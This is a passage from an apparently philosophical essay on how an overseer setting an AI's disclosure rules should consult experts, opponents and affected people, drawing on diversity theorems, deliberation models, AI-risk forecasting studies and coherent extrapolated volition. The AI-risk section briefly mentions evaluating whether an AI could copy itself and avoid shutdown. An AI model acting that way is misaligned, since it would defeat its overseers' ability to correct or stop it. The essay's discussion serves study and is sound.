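Her own proposal divides the work. The public supplies judgments about cases, while the philosopher supplies principles and tries to reconcile the two. The argument goes like this:

1. Judgments about cases can support a principle only if people didn't derive them from that principle.
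2. Philosophers find this separation hard. They know what each principle implies, may have built careers on one, and seem to be unusually inclined to question an obvious reaction.
3. Members of the public may have reasons for their judgments, but they rarely have a systematic theory to protect. They resemble the independent assistants who classify a scientist's observations without knowing what result the scientist hopes for.
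4. So the public's judgments about cases should come first, unless philosophers' judgments are more reliable in some way that makes up for their bias.
5. The case for their greater reliability is too weak. More reflection didn't reduce the effects of order and framing, philosophers did no better than others in the studies then available, and they get little feedback.

Baderin considers two ways the public might do worse. People might confuse two questions, such as whether someone is responsible and whether he deserves punishment. They might also refuse to accept an invented case as described. For example, a layperson who reads about the hidden repair report may assume the buyer will get the car inspected anyway. Baderin thinks researchers can reduce both problems by wording cases carefully and checking what people understood.

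She allows that a philosopher may overrule some of the public's judgments. She also accepts that philosophers are probably better at seeing how principles and cases fit together, so her view is compatible with the more modest defense of their expertise.

Baderin's argument depends on the assumption that reflective equilibrium is a way of seeking moral truths that hold for everyone, so that a stranger's judgment is evidence about the same thing as the philosopher's. This assumption doesn't quite suit an overseer, who is trying to find out what she herself would conclude. If nine out of ten strangers would warn the buyer and the overseer still wouldn't after thinking it over, their reaction needn't show that she has misjudged her own values.

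But the worry about bias applies to her too. If she wrote her company's policy on confidentiality, her reactions to cases may just repeat it. To check for this, she could describe the car sale to strangers who have never read the policy, compare their reactions with hers, and, where they differ, ask herself whether she would still disagree if the policy didn't exist.

### Hearing experts as witnesses

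Experts can mix value judgments with facts, often without noticing. Suppose an investigator tells the overseer that 80% of the AI's warnings about deception are correct, and that this is accurate enough. The overseer can check the 80% figure, but "accurate enough" means that he thinks a false accusation is at most four times as bad as a correct warning is good. If she thinks it is five times as bad, she needs more than 83%, and his greater knowledge of fraud is no reason for her to adopt his ratio.

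One remedy is to hear experts only as witnesses, who advise by answering questions about their subject. The overseer would ask the investigator how often the AI is right, how he knows and how often he has been wrong before, but not what the AI should do. Citizens question experts in a similar way at Deliberative Polls.

This protects her ratio, but choosing which facts to report also involves judgment. The investigator could say that eight warnings in ten are right, or that two in ten accuse an innocent person. The disease experiments suggest that the wording might affect her, so she should ask for both. He also has to decide what counts as deception. If he includes evasive but lawful sales talk, the AI's warnings may look more accurate than they would under her own definition. She might catch this by having an expert with a different outlook question him.

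An honest expert can also mislead the overseer because his experience comes from unusual cases. Suppose the AI detects 90% of deceptions and wrongly flags 5% of honest users. An investigator sees people whom somebody already suspects. If 600 of 1,000 suspects are guilty, the AI flags 540 of them and 20 of the innocent, so 96% of its warnings are right. Among ordinary users, perhaps only 20 in 1,000 are deceiving anyone. The AI then flags 18 of those and 49 honest people, so only 27% of its warnings are right. The overseer needs the figure for the people who will actually use the AI.

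A good witness can help an overseer write a better rule. Suppose a tester finds that an AI allowed to warn only when it has seen a document, such as the repair report, catches just 10 of the 20 deceivers but wrongly flags only one honest user, so about 91% of its warnings are right. An overseer who wants the AI to be 75% sure should now let it warn when it has seen a document and have it keep quiet otherwise. An overseer who thinks a false accusation is 20 times as bad as a correct warning is good needs it to be 95% sure, and should still have it keep quiet. The two overseers reach different answers from the same testimony because their values differ, as a witness's evidence should allow.

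Buyers and sellers might well accept the tester's figures, especially if he works for neither the AI company nor the car trade, but his expertise gives them no reason to accept the overseer's ratio. A panel of only fraud investigators would make it harder for her to keep her own ratio, since people who spend their careers with fraud victims may all lean towards telling. They would then form an enclave, and her view could drift with theirs if she stayed to discuss what the AI should do.

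## Diverse viewpoints and deliberate opponents

An overseer who worries that her experts all have similar leanings could look for people who disagree with them. But "diverse" can describe at least four kinds of group, so advice to consult a diverse group is too vague to help her decide whom to invite.

Co-deliberators may differ in method. To find out whether a repair report is genuine, a mechanic would inspect the engine, an investigator would phone the garage, and a programmer would look at the file's history. Co-deliberators may also differ in values, as a privacy campaigner and a consumer advocate might even if they agreed on every fact about the car. A sincere dissenter believes the group is wrong, for whatever reason. An opponent may also argue against the group because of a role or an interest, like a colleague the overseer asks to play devil's advocate or a lobbyist paid by car dealers.

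*Multiple diversity concepts and their ethical-epistemic implications* warns that people value different kinds of diversity for different reasons, and that ignoring the differences leads to unjustified conclusions. The two best-known mathematical arguments for diversity concern differences in people's estimates and methods, so neither shows that an overseer should invite people with different values.

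### When wrong guesses cancel out

Suppose the AI wrongly accuses 10 of every 1,000 honest users, and three co-deliberators guess 6, 12 and 15. Their average guess is 11, which is closer to the truth than any of theirs. An identity explains why:

squared error of the group mean = average squared individual error − variance of the estimates

The guesses miss by 4, 2 and 5, so the squared errors are 16, 4 and 25, which average 15. The guesses lie 5, 1 and 4 away from the group's mean of 11. The squared distances are 25, 1 and 16, and their average, the variance, is 14. The identity gives 15 − 14 = 1, which matches the mean's squared error because the mean misses by 1.

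This holds for any numbers. Each person's error is the group's error plus that person's distance from the group mean. When we square and average these sums, the cross terms disappear because the distances add up to zero.

It follows that the squared error of the mean can never exceed the average squared error of the members. But choosing people whose guesses are far apart won't necessarily make the group more accurate, because changing a guess affects both terms on the right. If the third person guesses 21 instead of 15, the variance rises from 14 to 38, but the average squared error rises from 15 to 47, so the group's squared error rises from 1 to 9. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) discusses this identity, under the name "Diversity Prediction Theorem", among results that people have misapplied. The original three guesses averaged out well because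 they fell on both sides of the true value, and the overseer can't choose people for that unless she already has some idea what that value is.

### Whether diversity beats ability

The other argument comes from *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (Hong and Page, 2004). In its model, a problem has a finite number of possible solutions, each with a value, and exactly one is best. A problem-solver is a fixed procedure that starts from any solution and returns one that is at least as good. Running it again from there brings no further improvement. When several solvers work together, each starts from the solution where another got stuck.

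*Does (mis)communication mitigate the upshot of diversity?* describes such problems as rugged landscapes, where each point is a possible solution and its height is how good that solution is. A solver climbs until its procedure finds no higher ground, which may leave it on a minor peak. A solver with a different procedure may be able to climb higher from there.

The theorem has three further conditions:

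1. Every solver sometimes fails to reach the best solution.
2. At every solution except the best one, at least one solver can make an improvement.
3. One solver has a higher average result than all the others.

Under these conditions, at some group sizes, a random group of solvers outperforms an equally large group of the best solvers from a larger random draw. Page summarized this result by saying that diversity trumps ability.

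The mathematician Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, argues that the theorem nearly restates its assumptions. She imagines six solvers, one for each face of a die. A random group chosen by fifty rolls almost certainly includes all six, and by the second condition all six together always find the best solution. If we instead roll 10,000 times and keep the best fifty solvers, we almost certainly get fifty copies of the single best solver, which all get stuck in the same places. The random group does better because it contains every solver, including the best one. Real groups don't contain fifty copies of one person, and the theorem doesn't cover groups that include only some of the available solvers. Thompson also found that the theorem is false as published, because it needs the further assumption that no two solutions have the same value.

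Hong and Page also ran a simulation without such huge groups. Solvers searched for the highest of 2,000 values arranged in a circle, each using its own three step sizes between 1 and 20. Ten random solvers outperformed the ten best of the 6,840 possible ones. Thompson reproduced this result but disputed that diversity explained it. If it did, the most diverse groups should have done even better, but every maximally diverse group she tried did worse than the median of 200 random groups. She concluded that the simulation illustrates the benefits of randomness, which computer scientists already knew.

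Some philosophers accept the simulation's result on its own terms but reply that it doesn't show that diverse groups beat experts. The simulation's best solvers are those that score highest on one random problem, whereas real expertise carries over to similar problems. An investigator who has solved a hundred fraud cases will probably do well on the next. Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022), in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, found that the models don't reliably show when diversity beats ability. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* removes the copies and proves a rival theorem, "ability trumps diversity", under assumptions it describes as more realistic.

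The overseer still has some reason to add a competent person who uses a different method, but not to replace competent people with people chosen at random. If a mechanic can't tell whether a repair report is genuine, a second mechanic with the same training may get stuck at the same point, while a programmer might not.

Both mathematical results also require a right answer. The guesses of 6, 12 and 15 have errors only because there is a true value, 10. If three co-deliberators rate the car question 2, 5 and 8, their ratings have a variance of 6, but without a true value there is no average error to subtract it from. Hong and Page's solvers similarly need to agree on which solutions are better. An investigator might improve the AI's detection of fraud by letting it search users' private messages. A privacy campaigner would consider this a worse solution and undo it, and the two could go back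 and forth forever.

### Sincere dissenters and devil's advocates

On questions of value, then, the case for inviting opponents has to rest on how they affect the overseer's thinking. If so, it might not matter whether they believe what they say. An overseer who can't find a sincere opponent could ask a colleague to act as one.

In experiments published in 2001, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared sincere dissenters with people who played devil's advocate. The sincere dissenters stimulated more original thinking. Role-played opposition also tended to make people think of further reasons for the view they already held, which is the opposite of what an overseer would want.

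One possible explanation is that people don't feel they have to answer someone they know agrees with them. If the overseer's colleague favours 6 but has instructions to argue for 2, she can admire his performance without changing her view. He may also argue badly. As Christiano noted, the strong arguments for a view tend to come from people who take it seriously, and the colleague has had only an afternoon to prepare. A privacy campaigner who has argued for confidentiality for ten years knows which objections people raise and how to answer them.

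These experiments measured the thinking that dissent provoked. An overseer can have many original thoughts and still reach a poor conclusion, so the experiments are better evidence about how to get her to reconsider than about whether she will end up right.

### Eight weeks of disagreement about AI risk

Sincere dissenters may not persuade each other, even when they are well informed and have plenty of time. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this with people who disagree about whether AI threatens humanity.

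Its first attempt was the 2022 tournament in which experts and superforecasters spent four months discussing threats to humanity, with incentives to share their best arguments. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group changed the other's views much.

The institute then organized an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes eight weeks of work by 22 people in April and May 2023. The 11 "concerned" participants were experts in relevant fields. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. They all read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned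 participant spent 31.

| Median forecast | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
| The same, at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
| AI outperforms humans in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| AI causes one of several very bad outcomes within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |

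An existential catastrophe here meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Even the small movement wasn't all due to argument, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts credited the attention that policymakers and the public had begun to give AI risk after GPT-4's release.

Each side could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap. They largely agreed about whether very capable AI would arrive this century, but differed over how soon AI would far surpass humans in everything, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. These differences reflected different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants thought of the many large animals that died out after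 humans arrived. The concerned participants also gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments, which the sceptics distrusted as a way of forecasting.

The participants also looked for cruxes, meaning questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. For example, someone who puts the risk at 25% might expect to lower this to 6.2% if some event happens and raise it to 29.7% if it doesn't. If the event has a 20% chance, the weighted average of these figures equals the current estimate of 25%, as it should.

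One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, or a similar group would find that an AI could do things like copy itself and avoid shutdown. For the median pair of opponents, learning the answer would narrow a gap of 22.7 percentage points by only about 1.2 points on average. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that when people disagree this strongly, a single question is unlikely to narrow the gap much more, because if such a question existed, they would already disagree less.

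An overseer who listened to all this would learn what the two sides disagree about, but would still have to decide whom to believe. Averaging their medians would give her a risk estimate of about 10%, roughly 80 times the sceptics' median and half the concerned group's. Their short-run forecasting records wouldn't help her much either, as the 2022 tournament showed.

Events may narrow disagreements more than argument does. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares a panel's forecasts, made nine months apart, of how important AI will be by 2040. The scale has ten levels, with credit cards at 7, electricity at 8 and the rise of humans at 10. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which roughly halved the gap. Superforecasters now expect AI to complete eight-hour software tasks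 reliably by 2028, two years earlier than the experts do. But the panel wasn't divided into worried and unworried camps, and a technology can be very important without being dangerous.

Opponents can converge when they can run a decisive test. Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, in *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (2026), brought together rival researchers who disagreed about when people overestimate the share of minority faces in a display. An AI model organized their competing claims and drafted experiments, which the researchers then refined. After they saw the results of two of these experiments, the two camps' confidence in the main hypotheses converged. The overseer could settle a dispute about the AI's accuracy this way, but not one about how much confidentiality matters or what will happen in 2100.

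Opinions can also move quickly when hardly anyone disagrees. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* surveyed 89 people who chose to attend an event at Harvard in March 2026. Their median estimate of the risk that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. They may have heard good arguments, but they arrived unusually worried, so the event looks more like an enclave of like-minded people than a debate between opponents.

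The overseer would benefit from knowing what kind of disagreement she is hearing. *Why They Disagree* sorts the premises in podcast debates about AI risk into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. The car question involves all four. She can settle a definition and check a figure, but if only the moral premise remains, another week of debate may not bring the opponents any closer.

### What only one member knows

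Inviting someone with unusual knowledge doesn't guarantee that the group will use it. *Information Sharing in Small Group Deliberation* (Myers, 2009) reviews research on this problem, starting with a 1985 experiment by Garold Stasser and William Titus. Groups spend more time on information that everyone already has than on information that only a few members have, and the widely known information influences their decisions more. Later studies found the same tendency when they varied group size, the time available and whether the task had a clear correct answer.

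Widely known facts tend to dominate a discussion partly because they have already shaped several people's opinions before anyone speaks. Suppose four of the overseer's five co-deliberators know only that the AI is right 90% of the time. The fifth, a tester, also knows that it often misreads messages written in a second language. The 90% figure will come up repeatedly, but the tester's warning may come up only once.

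Myers reports two remedies that work. The organizers can give everyone all the information beforehand, or they can tell the group who has special knowledge of what. The overseer could therefore introduce the tester as the person who knows about the AI's mistakes.

People may also deliberately withhold information. In Myers's own experiment, groups of three chose which of two candidates a political club should endorse. Each member earned $5 if the club endorsed the candidate that member favoured, and $10 if it endorsed the eventual winner. A member who wants to earn the most should therefore abandon a favourite only if the other candidate has more than a 75% chance of winning.

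Suppose the overseer favours Jones and an adviser favours Davies. A public clue, which is right 70% of the time, points to Davies. The adviser also has an equally reliable private clue. If it points to Davies too, Davies has about an 84% chance of winning, and both should back him. If it points to Jones, the clues cancel out and each should stick with their favourite, so the adviser has a reason to lie. The overseer knows this, so she can't rely on the adviser even when he is telling the truth.

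If the adviser's clue is right 95% of the time, he no longer has a reason to lie. If it points to Jones, Davies has only an 11% chance, and the adviser himself would want to back Jones. So opponents can credibly share evidence strong enough to overcome what each of them wants. They have more trouble credibly sharing moderately strong evidence, which would change the overseer's mind but not the adviser's.

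Myers's groups chose correctly three times out of five when the private information belonged to the lone minority member and the others didn't know he had it. They chose correctly four times out of five when the informed member was in the majority or the others knew who was informed, but not both. When both were true, all 12 groups chose correctly. Myers predicted this pattern, but with so few groups it could easily be chance.

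### Opponents who want to win

In those groups, the most anyone could gain by lying was a few dollars. An AI that follows the overseer's judgment could affect every car sale its users make, so the people around her have much stronger reasons to influence her. Christiano saw this problem in deliberation generally, since anyone in a position to teach you something can also choose what to leave out, say misleading things, and play on your fears and biases. A consumer advocate might truthfully tell the overseer about a crash caused by faulty brakes without mentioning that such crashes are rare.

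Inviting a rival is a partial defence. The privacy campaigner has a motive to point out how rare the crashes are, and she may know the figures. But she can't argue the overseer out of a fear as easily as she can correct a number, and she might respond with a frightening story of her own. Christiano also worried that the possibility of manipulation would start a race in which each side wanted to become smarter faster than the other, even though both might prefer to take their time. Each could end up relying on AI systems it had no good reason to trust.

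One of his suggestions is that the parties separate, deliberate on their own, possibly for a very long time, and reconvene when they are ready. The overseer might have the campaigners and the advocates work out their positions in separate groups, while she does the same alone or with people she trusts. The separation protects her while it lasts, but it also keeps everyone from learning from the other side. Each group may also drift, as enclaves do.

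When the groups reconvene, one may have spent the time apart preparing to manipulate the others, who would have trouble detecting this. Christiano thought the groups might share details of their history to restore trust. The overseer could ask for full records of each group's meetings, but a group that expects her to read them can stage its meetings for her.

Another suggestion is for the co-deliberators to agree on limits to manipulation early, before suspicion grows. For instance, they might promise to hand over whole documents instead of extracts, and to speak to the overseer only when their rivals are present. Such limits are never quite neutral, because they hurt whoever benefits most from the banned methods. A ban on personal stories would hurt the advocate who relies on a crash victim's story more than the privacy campaigner, whose best evidence is statistical. Christiano observed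 in a related context that people find it easier to agree on fair treatment before they know who will have the advantage. The co-deliberators might likewise accept stricter limits before they learn which way the overseer leans.

He expected all of this to be messy and didn't think anyone had a clean solution.

### Whether the overseer could be a neutral listener

Even honest opponents choose what to disclose, because nobody has time to explain everything they know. *Deliberation and epistemic democracy* (Ding and Pivato, 2021) models this with people who want the same thing and argue in good faith but have different evidence.

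The group must answer a yes-or-no question that has a right answer. Each piece of evidence supports one answer, and all pieces are equally reliable. People start with no leaning and believe whichever answer has more support in the public evidence and their private evidence combined. They can see which answer the majority favours, but not one another's private evidence. Explaining evidence takes effort, so people speak only if they disagree with the majority, and they disclose only evidence that supports their current view. Discussion stops when nobody who disagrees with the majority has any such evidence left to disclose. The question is whether the group then gives the answer it would have given if everyone had disclosed everything.

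If one person speaks at a time, it always does so provided that no two people have the same private evidence and at least one person is neutral, meaning that their private evidence is evenly balanced or that they have none. If the public evidence favours one side at the start, at least one person must also disagree with it.

The guarantee is much weaker if everyone who disagrees speaks at once. It then holds only if the public evidence starts out balanced, neutral people stay silent, and at most four people have private evidence that leans either way. With five, the group can decide wrongly. For example, three advisers each have one piece of evidence for telling, two each have one piece against, and the overseer has none. The majority favours telling, so the two opponents speak. The other three each now see two pieces against and only their own for, so they change sides. Everybody now agrees,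 so nobody mentions the three pieces of evidence for telling, and the group wrongly decides against it. If the first opponent had spoken alone, the others would have had a reason to answer before the second spoke, and the group would have decided correctly.

In Ding and Pivato's model the majority decides, but the same reasoning works if the advisers try to persuade only the overseer, who decides alone. Suppose she has no private evidence and the public evidence starts even. Whenever one extra piece of evidence makes her lean towards telling, anyone whose undisclosed evidence points the other way will disagree with her and speak. So the balance of public evidence never moves more than one piece from even, and she can't settle on an answer while the undisclosed evidence is against it.

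But the overseer in the car example starts at 6. If her leaning comes from evidence that only she has, she isn't neutral, and this can mislead even honest advisers. Say she has two private pieces of evidence for telling, an adviser has another two, and an opponent has three against. To persuade her, the opponent has to disclose all three. The adviser, who doesn't know about her evidence, then sees three pieces against and only his own two for, so he switches sides too. She decides against telling, though four of the seven pieces favour it.

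She can fix this by disclosing her evidence before anyone else speaks, because she then has no private evidence left. But advisers who want to please her will know what she would like to hear.

If her leaning comes from her values, disclosure doesn't make her neutral, and the model's assumption that everyone wants the same thing probably fails too. She could still use the model for part of her question. For example, if she wants the AI to be 75% sure, she can ask her advisers only whether it reaches that level. That question has a right answer, and she can be neutral about it. A lobbyist who wants a particular result will still not argue in good faith, so she needs to check his evidence and give his rivals a chance to respond.

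*Deliberation as Evidence Disclosure* (Chingoma and Haret) studies a similar model with more than two options. They find that a small but very vocal group can sway everyone else towards a worse option. When people speak only for an option they think strictly better than the current favourite, the group is guaranteed to reach the correct result, however the evidence is spread, only if the best option has many times more evidence than the next best. A group of five needs five times as much. Limiting how much each person can disclose at once and choosing the order of speakers carefully can give better guarantees, so the overseer has reason to chair the discussion fairly strictly.

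These models also suggest a use for the devil's advocate. Suppose three advisers all know two pieces of evidence for telling, and each privately has a different piece against. Each adviser sees two pieces for and one against, so they all favour telling and nobody mentions the evidence against, although the combined evidence is three to two against telling. A sincere dissenter would speak up, but this group doesn't have one. Someone assigned to ask each adviser for the best reason against telling would bring out all three pieces, even if he favoured telling himself.

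## People affected by the decision

The man selling his car and the person buying it have something to lose, while the experts, campaigners and devil's advocates discussing the car question may not. Many people would say that this entitles the buyer and seller to take part. Political theorists call this the all-affected principle: everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, trace it to a maxim in the law code of the Roman emperor Justinian, "What touches all similarly must be approved by all."

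### Who counts as affected

A related principle covers only people subjected to a decision, meaning those who have to obey whoever makes it. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* (Lagerspetz, 2015) gives the example of Olympe de Gouges, who argued during the French Revolution that if women had a right to mount the scaffold, they should also have a right to enter the legislature. In the car example, this principle would roughly include the seller, who has accepted the AI company's terms, but not the buyer, who hasn't. That seems wrong, since the buyer may end up with faulty brakes.

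But it is hard to say who is affected. The philosopher Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that this often depends on what is decided. If so, the overseer would have to decide before she knew whom to invite to deliberate with her. If the AI warns the buyer, it affects both the buyer and the seller. If it keeps quiet, the sale goes ahead as it would have without the AI, so on a strictly causal reading the decision affects nobody, even though the buyer drives away in a dangerous car.

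Goodin's solution is to include everyone whom any of the options could affect. That covers both the buyer and the seller, but also almost everybody else. Lagerspetz explains that an hour or a dollar spent on one thing could have been spent on another, so everyone has a possible interest in every decision. Goodin accepts that in principle this means giving "virtually everyone a vote on virtually everything virtually everywhere in the world". He admits that this isn't feasible and suggests looking for the best approximation.

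Lagerspetz objects that people wanted to use the principle to draw boundaries, and on Goodin's reading they no longer can. The principle isn't even a reason to choose the largest feasible group. If the whole world can't decide the car question, it doesn't follow that a whole country should, because the reasons against asking the world may also apply to asking the country.

Goodin thought that including too many people would do no harm, because people with nothing at stake would vote at random and cancel one another out. Lagerspetz imagines a thousand affected people voting alongside a million unaffected ones, and replies that real people also vote on prejudices, mistakes and opinions about how others should live. If the million split 51% to 49%, their majority of 20,000 outvotes the thousand. Even random votes don't cancel exactly. If the million voted by coin flip, the gap between their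 two sides would typically be around 1,000, so the affected people would lose about 16% of the time even if they all voted the same way.

*The All-Affected Principle Reconsidered* (Hultin Rosenberg, 2020) offers a more moderate version, which would include everyone affected by the foreseeable consequences of decisions a state has the authority and capacity to make. For the overseer, this would mean including the AI's users and the people they deal with.

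Some affected people may still have no real claim to a say in the decision. In an example from ANU's *Thesis Proposal Review*, Sherlock bets Mycroft £500 that Mary will accept John's offer of marriage. Mary's answer affects Sherlock, but he surely has no right to help decide it. A car dealer who profits whenever the AI exposes a private seller is in much the same position. The overseer therefore has to judge which interests count, and she can't leave that judgment to the affected people without first deciding who is affected.

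### Weighting people by their stake

Even among people with a real claim, some have much more to lose than others. Brighouse and Fleurbaey, in *Democracy and Proportionality*, propose that people's power over a decision should be proportional to their stake in it. A person's stake is how much the options differ in their effect on that person's interests, not how strongly the person feels about them. On this view, equal votes are right in national elections because citizens have roughly equal stakes in them.

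Let I(x) measure how well option x serves a person's interests. Their weight in a vote between x and y is

weight = |f(I(x)) − f(I(y))|

where f can give extra importance to gains for people who are badly off. If everyone votes for the option that serves them better, the winner is always the option with the higher total of f(I). The votes for x add up to what its supporters would gain from it, and the votes against add up to what its opponents would lose.

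Suppose the AI would warn a buyer in 100 cases and would be right in 80 of them. For simplicity, this example counts everyone's gains and losses at face value and ignores the buyers who receive mistaken warnings. Each of the 80 deceived buyers gains 3 from a warning, and each deceiving seller loses 1 because the AI broke his confidence. Each of the 20 honest sellers loses 6. If votes are equal, the sellers win by 100 to 80 and the AI keeps quiet, but if votes are weighted by how much each person gains or loses, the buyers win by 240 to 200.

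However, if a false accusation costs an honest seller 10 instead of 6, the weighted vote is 280 to 240 for keeping quiet. So the overseer can't set the weights until she knows how bad a false accusation is compared with the good of a correct warning, and that ratio was the main value judgment she wanted help with. Brighouse and Fleurbaey point out that a vote is still useful when we know how large people's stakes are but not which option they prefer. But in the car example, it's fairly clear what each side prefers, and people dispute the size of the stakes.

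Weighted votes also work badly in small groups. If one person has one vote and three others have two each, any two of those three have a majority, so the person with one vote can never change the result. Brighouse and Fleurbaey note that this matters much less in large electorates, but an overseer might have only four co-deliberators.

Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, agree that stakes should determine votes but object to Brighouse and Fleurbaey's recommendation to measure stakes by a theory of social justice. People disagree about justice, so this would impose one theory before anyone had voted. Giving the worst-off extra weight could also backfire, because a poor voter might help elect someone whose policies make him poorer, which would give him even more weight at the next election.

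They also argue that the proposal could give a badly-off person who is barely affected more weight than someone whose life plans depend on the decision. This criticism seems unfair because the formula gives anyone who is barely affected a small weight unless f strongly favours the worst-off.

Another proposal, by Goodin and Tanasoca, would let people show what they care about. Everyone would have the same total voting power and could divide it among the decisions that affect them. If the overseer had 20 questions about disclosure, a buyer could put most of his votes on the ones about car sales. Angell and Huseby object that someone affected by many decisions would have less control over each, which they consider a poor way to respect people's control over their own lives.

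### Informing the overseer and having a say

Affected people know what a decision does to them. A buyer whose brakes failed can tell the overseer that he couldn't afford an inspection, or that the seller was so friendly that asking for one felt rude. An honest seller can tell her how long it took to clear his name after an AI accused him. They can tell her these things as advisers, and a recorded interview might work nearly as well. If she only wants information, she should choose the people with the most to teach her, even if their experiences are unusual.

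They also have a claim to be heard because they will have to live with the result. Advising her does much less to satisfy this claim. Suppose she listens to the buyer and settles on 3. She may have learned everything he could teach her, but he had no power over the result except through her willingness to listen. Fung and Gray count speaking at a public meeting as a kind of influence, so an adviser has some. But every buyer has this claim, including those with nothing unusual to report, and the man whose brakes failed can't speak for the others unless they chose him.

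Giving affected people a share of the decision would meet their claim better, but it would make the result less faithful to the overseer. Suppose she favours 6, four buyers favour 9 and four honest sellers favour 2. The average is 5.6, so the AI leans slightly towards telling. Adding a fifth seller lowers the average to 5.2, and the AI leans towards keeping quiet. The result therefore depends on how many buyers and sellers somebody invited.

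She could do something in between. For example, she could promise the affected people a written answer to each of their objections but still make the decision herself. Or she could let buyers and sellers veto a rule, but only if both groups reject it.

### The user and the person the user deceives

In the car example, deceived buyers are harder to find than wrongly accused sellers. The AI company has its users' contact details and loses money if they leave, but it may know nothing about the people they write to. A deceived buyer also doesn't know that he has a stake, whereas an honest seller whom the AI accuses will usually find out quickly. If there are 100 deceived buyers and 100 wrongly accused sellers, but only a quarter of the buyers ever discover the truth, an open invitation could attract four sellers for every buyer. To correct this, the overseer could look for buyers through repair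 shops and consumer complaints.

She also has to decide which of the deceiving seller's interests to count. Angell and Huseby assume that any reasonable version of the principle will exclude interests in harming others, which presumably rules out his interest in getting rid of a dangerous car. But he also has an interest, which honest users share, in drafting private messages without an AI reporting on him.

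Sometimes the person who deceives is the one who needs protection. A woman might use the AI to write to a violent former husband and lie about where she lives. If the AI tells him the truth, he may kill her. An overseer who had heard only from cheated buyers and accused sellers might write a rule that exposes this woman, so the overseer should also invite users who had good reasons to deceive someone.

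### People who cannot speak for themselves

Some of those affected can't join any discussion. A young child may ride in the car with the faulty brakes. If the user is a dog breeder hiding how badly he treats his animals, the dogs may have more at stake than the customer. And if other AI companies copy the overseer's rule, it could affect people who aren't born yet.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey would give these individuals' share of power to trustees, choosing whoever is most likely to take correct account of their interests. A child could have different trustees for different issues. Parents usually know what their child needs now, but they have no special insight into the child's long-term political interests, which the whole electorate could represent instead.

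Lagerspetz replies that having a proxy counts as participating only if the person represented can authorize the proxy. Appointing someone to speak for future people may lead to better decisions, but it doesn't satisfy anyone's right to take part. So proxies can add information but not much legitimacy. A vet can tell the overseer how the breeder's conditions harm the dogs, and she can check this as she would any expert's testimony. But if two proxies disagree about whether future people will want honest machines or discreet ones, none of those people can settle the argument, whereas a child may at least grow up and say that her proxy was wrong.

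Knowing exactly what is in the mind of someone who can't speak might not be enough to extrapolate their wishes well. Yudkowsky worried about extrapolating infants' wishes separately from everyone else's. Parents expect a baby to become an ordinary adult, but a six-month-old has no such plan, so the extrapolation might lead to something very different from what the parents expect.

### All of humankind or a chosen few

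Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, starts from everyone alive, partly because he thought the programmers of a powerful AI are ordinary people who don't deserve a bigger vote than anyone else. He also thought that if they favoured some people's wishes, the rest would have a motive to fight over the AI.

He also asked what advice he would give to al-Qaeda programmers who were building such an AI and sincerely feared making a mistake. Neither side would accept advice to adopt the other's values, but each could advise the other to include the whole world, so he took that advice himself. The overseer could use a similar test. If she cares a lot about confidentiality, she can imagine advising an overseer who cares nothing for it. That overseer would reject "consult privacy campaigners", but each might accept "consult people on both sides of a deception" from the other.

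Yudkowsky strongly disliked the idea of giving wise and kind people more weight. He argued that if the programmers define wisdom, they take over the world by proxy. And if even the wisest people aren't good enough as they are, the AI has to extrapolate what they would become, and it might as well do this for everyone.

*In favour of a selective CEV initial dynamic* argues instead for a small group, such as Nobel laureates, perhaps excluding Peace Prize winners. Scanning over seven billion brains may be impossible, and some people would refuse. A small group of similar people would have fewer conflicting wishes, so the AI would be more likely to get a clear answer. The essay also argues that laureates are less likely than humanity in general to turn out cruel, and that fairness is trivial compared with the joy and suffering at stake. It argues that it would be preferable for al-Qaeda to use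 all of humanity, but that this is no reason for others to do so when they can choose a better group.

One commenter replied that laureates differ from other people mostly in intelligence, which CEV already supplies, and that scientific achievement isn't strongly correlated with moral character. The essay concedes that a small group might all come under the influence of one person or ideology.

Including everyone still requires deciding who counts. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a reference page on the proposal, argues for including only living humans. It leaves out the dead partly because they can't protest, and animals partly because their extrapolated wishes might be very strange, though people who care about animals can still defend their interests. The page includes young children and uncontacted tribes, who can't protest either, because ignoring powerless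 living people seems worse and they will have to live in the resulting future.

A comment on the page points out that others could argue just as well for including everyone who has ever lived, or for weighting people by their current influence. If the aim is to prevent conflict, equal weights may be a bad choice, because they take influence away from the researchers, investors and regulators who could obstruct the project.

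Under Yudkowsky's plan, a strong, clear wish held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. Weighing wishes by their strength helps people with a lot at stake, but it can also reward spite. Arbital credits Thomas Cederborg with spotting this problem in a model where people bargain and, if they fail to agree, one person chosen at random decides everything. Suppose 1% of people want to make everyone else suffer, and this suffering would be 100 times as bad as the best outcome is good. For the others, failing to agree has an expected value of 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, which is worse than getting nothing. The 1% could therefore demand everything in return for leaving the rest alone.

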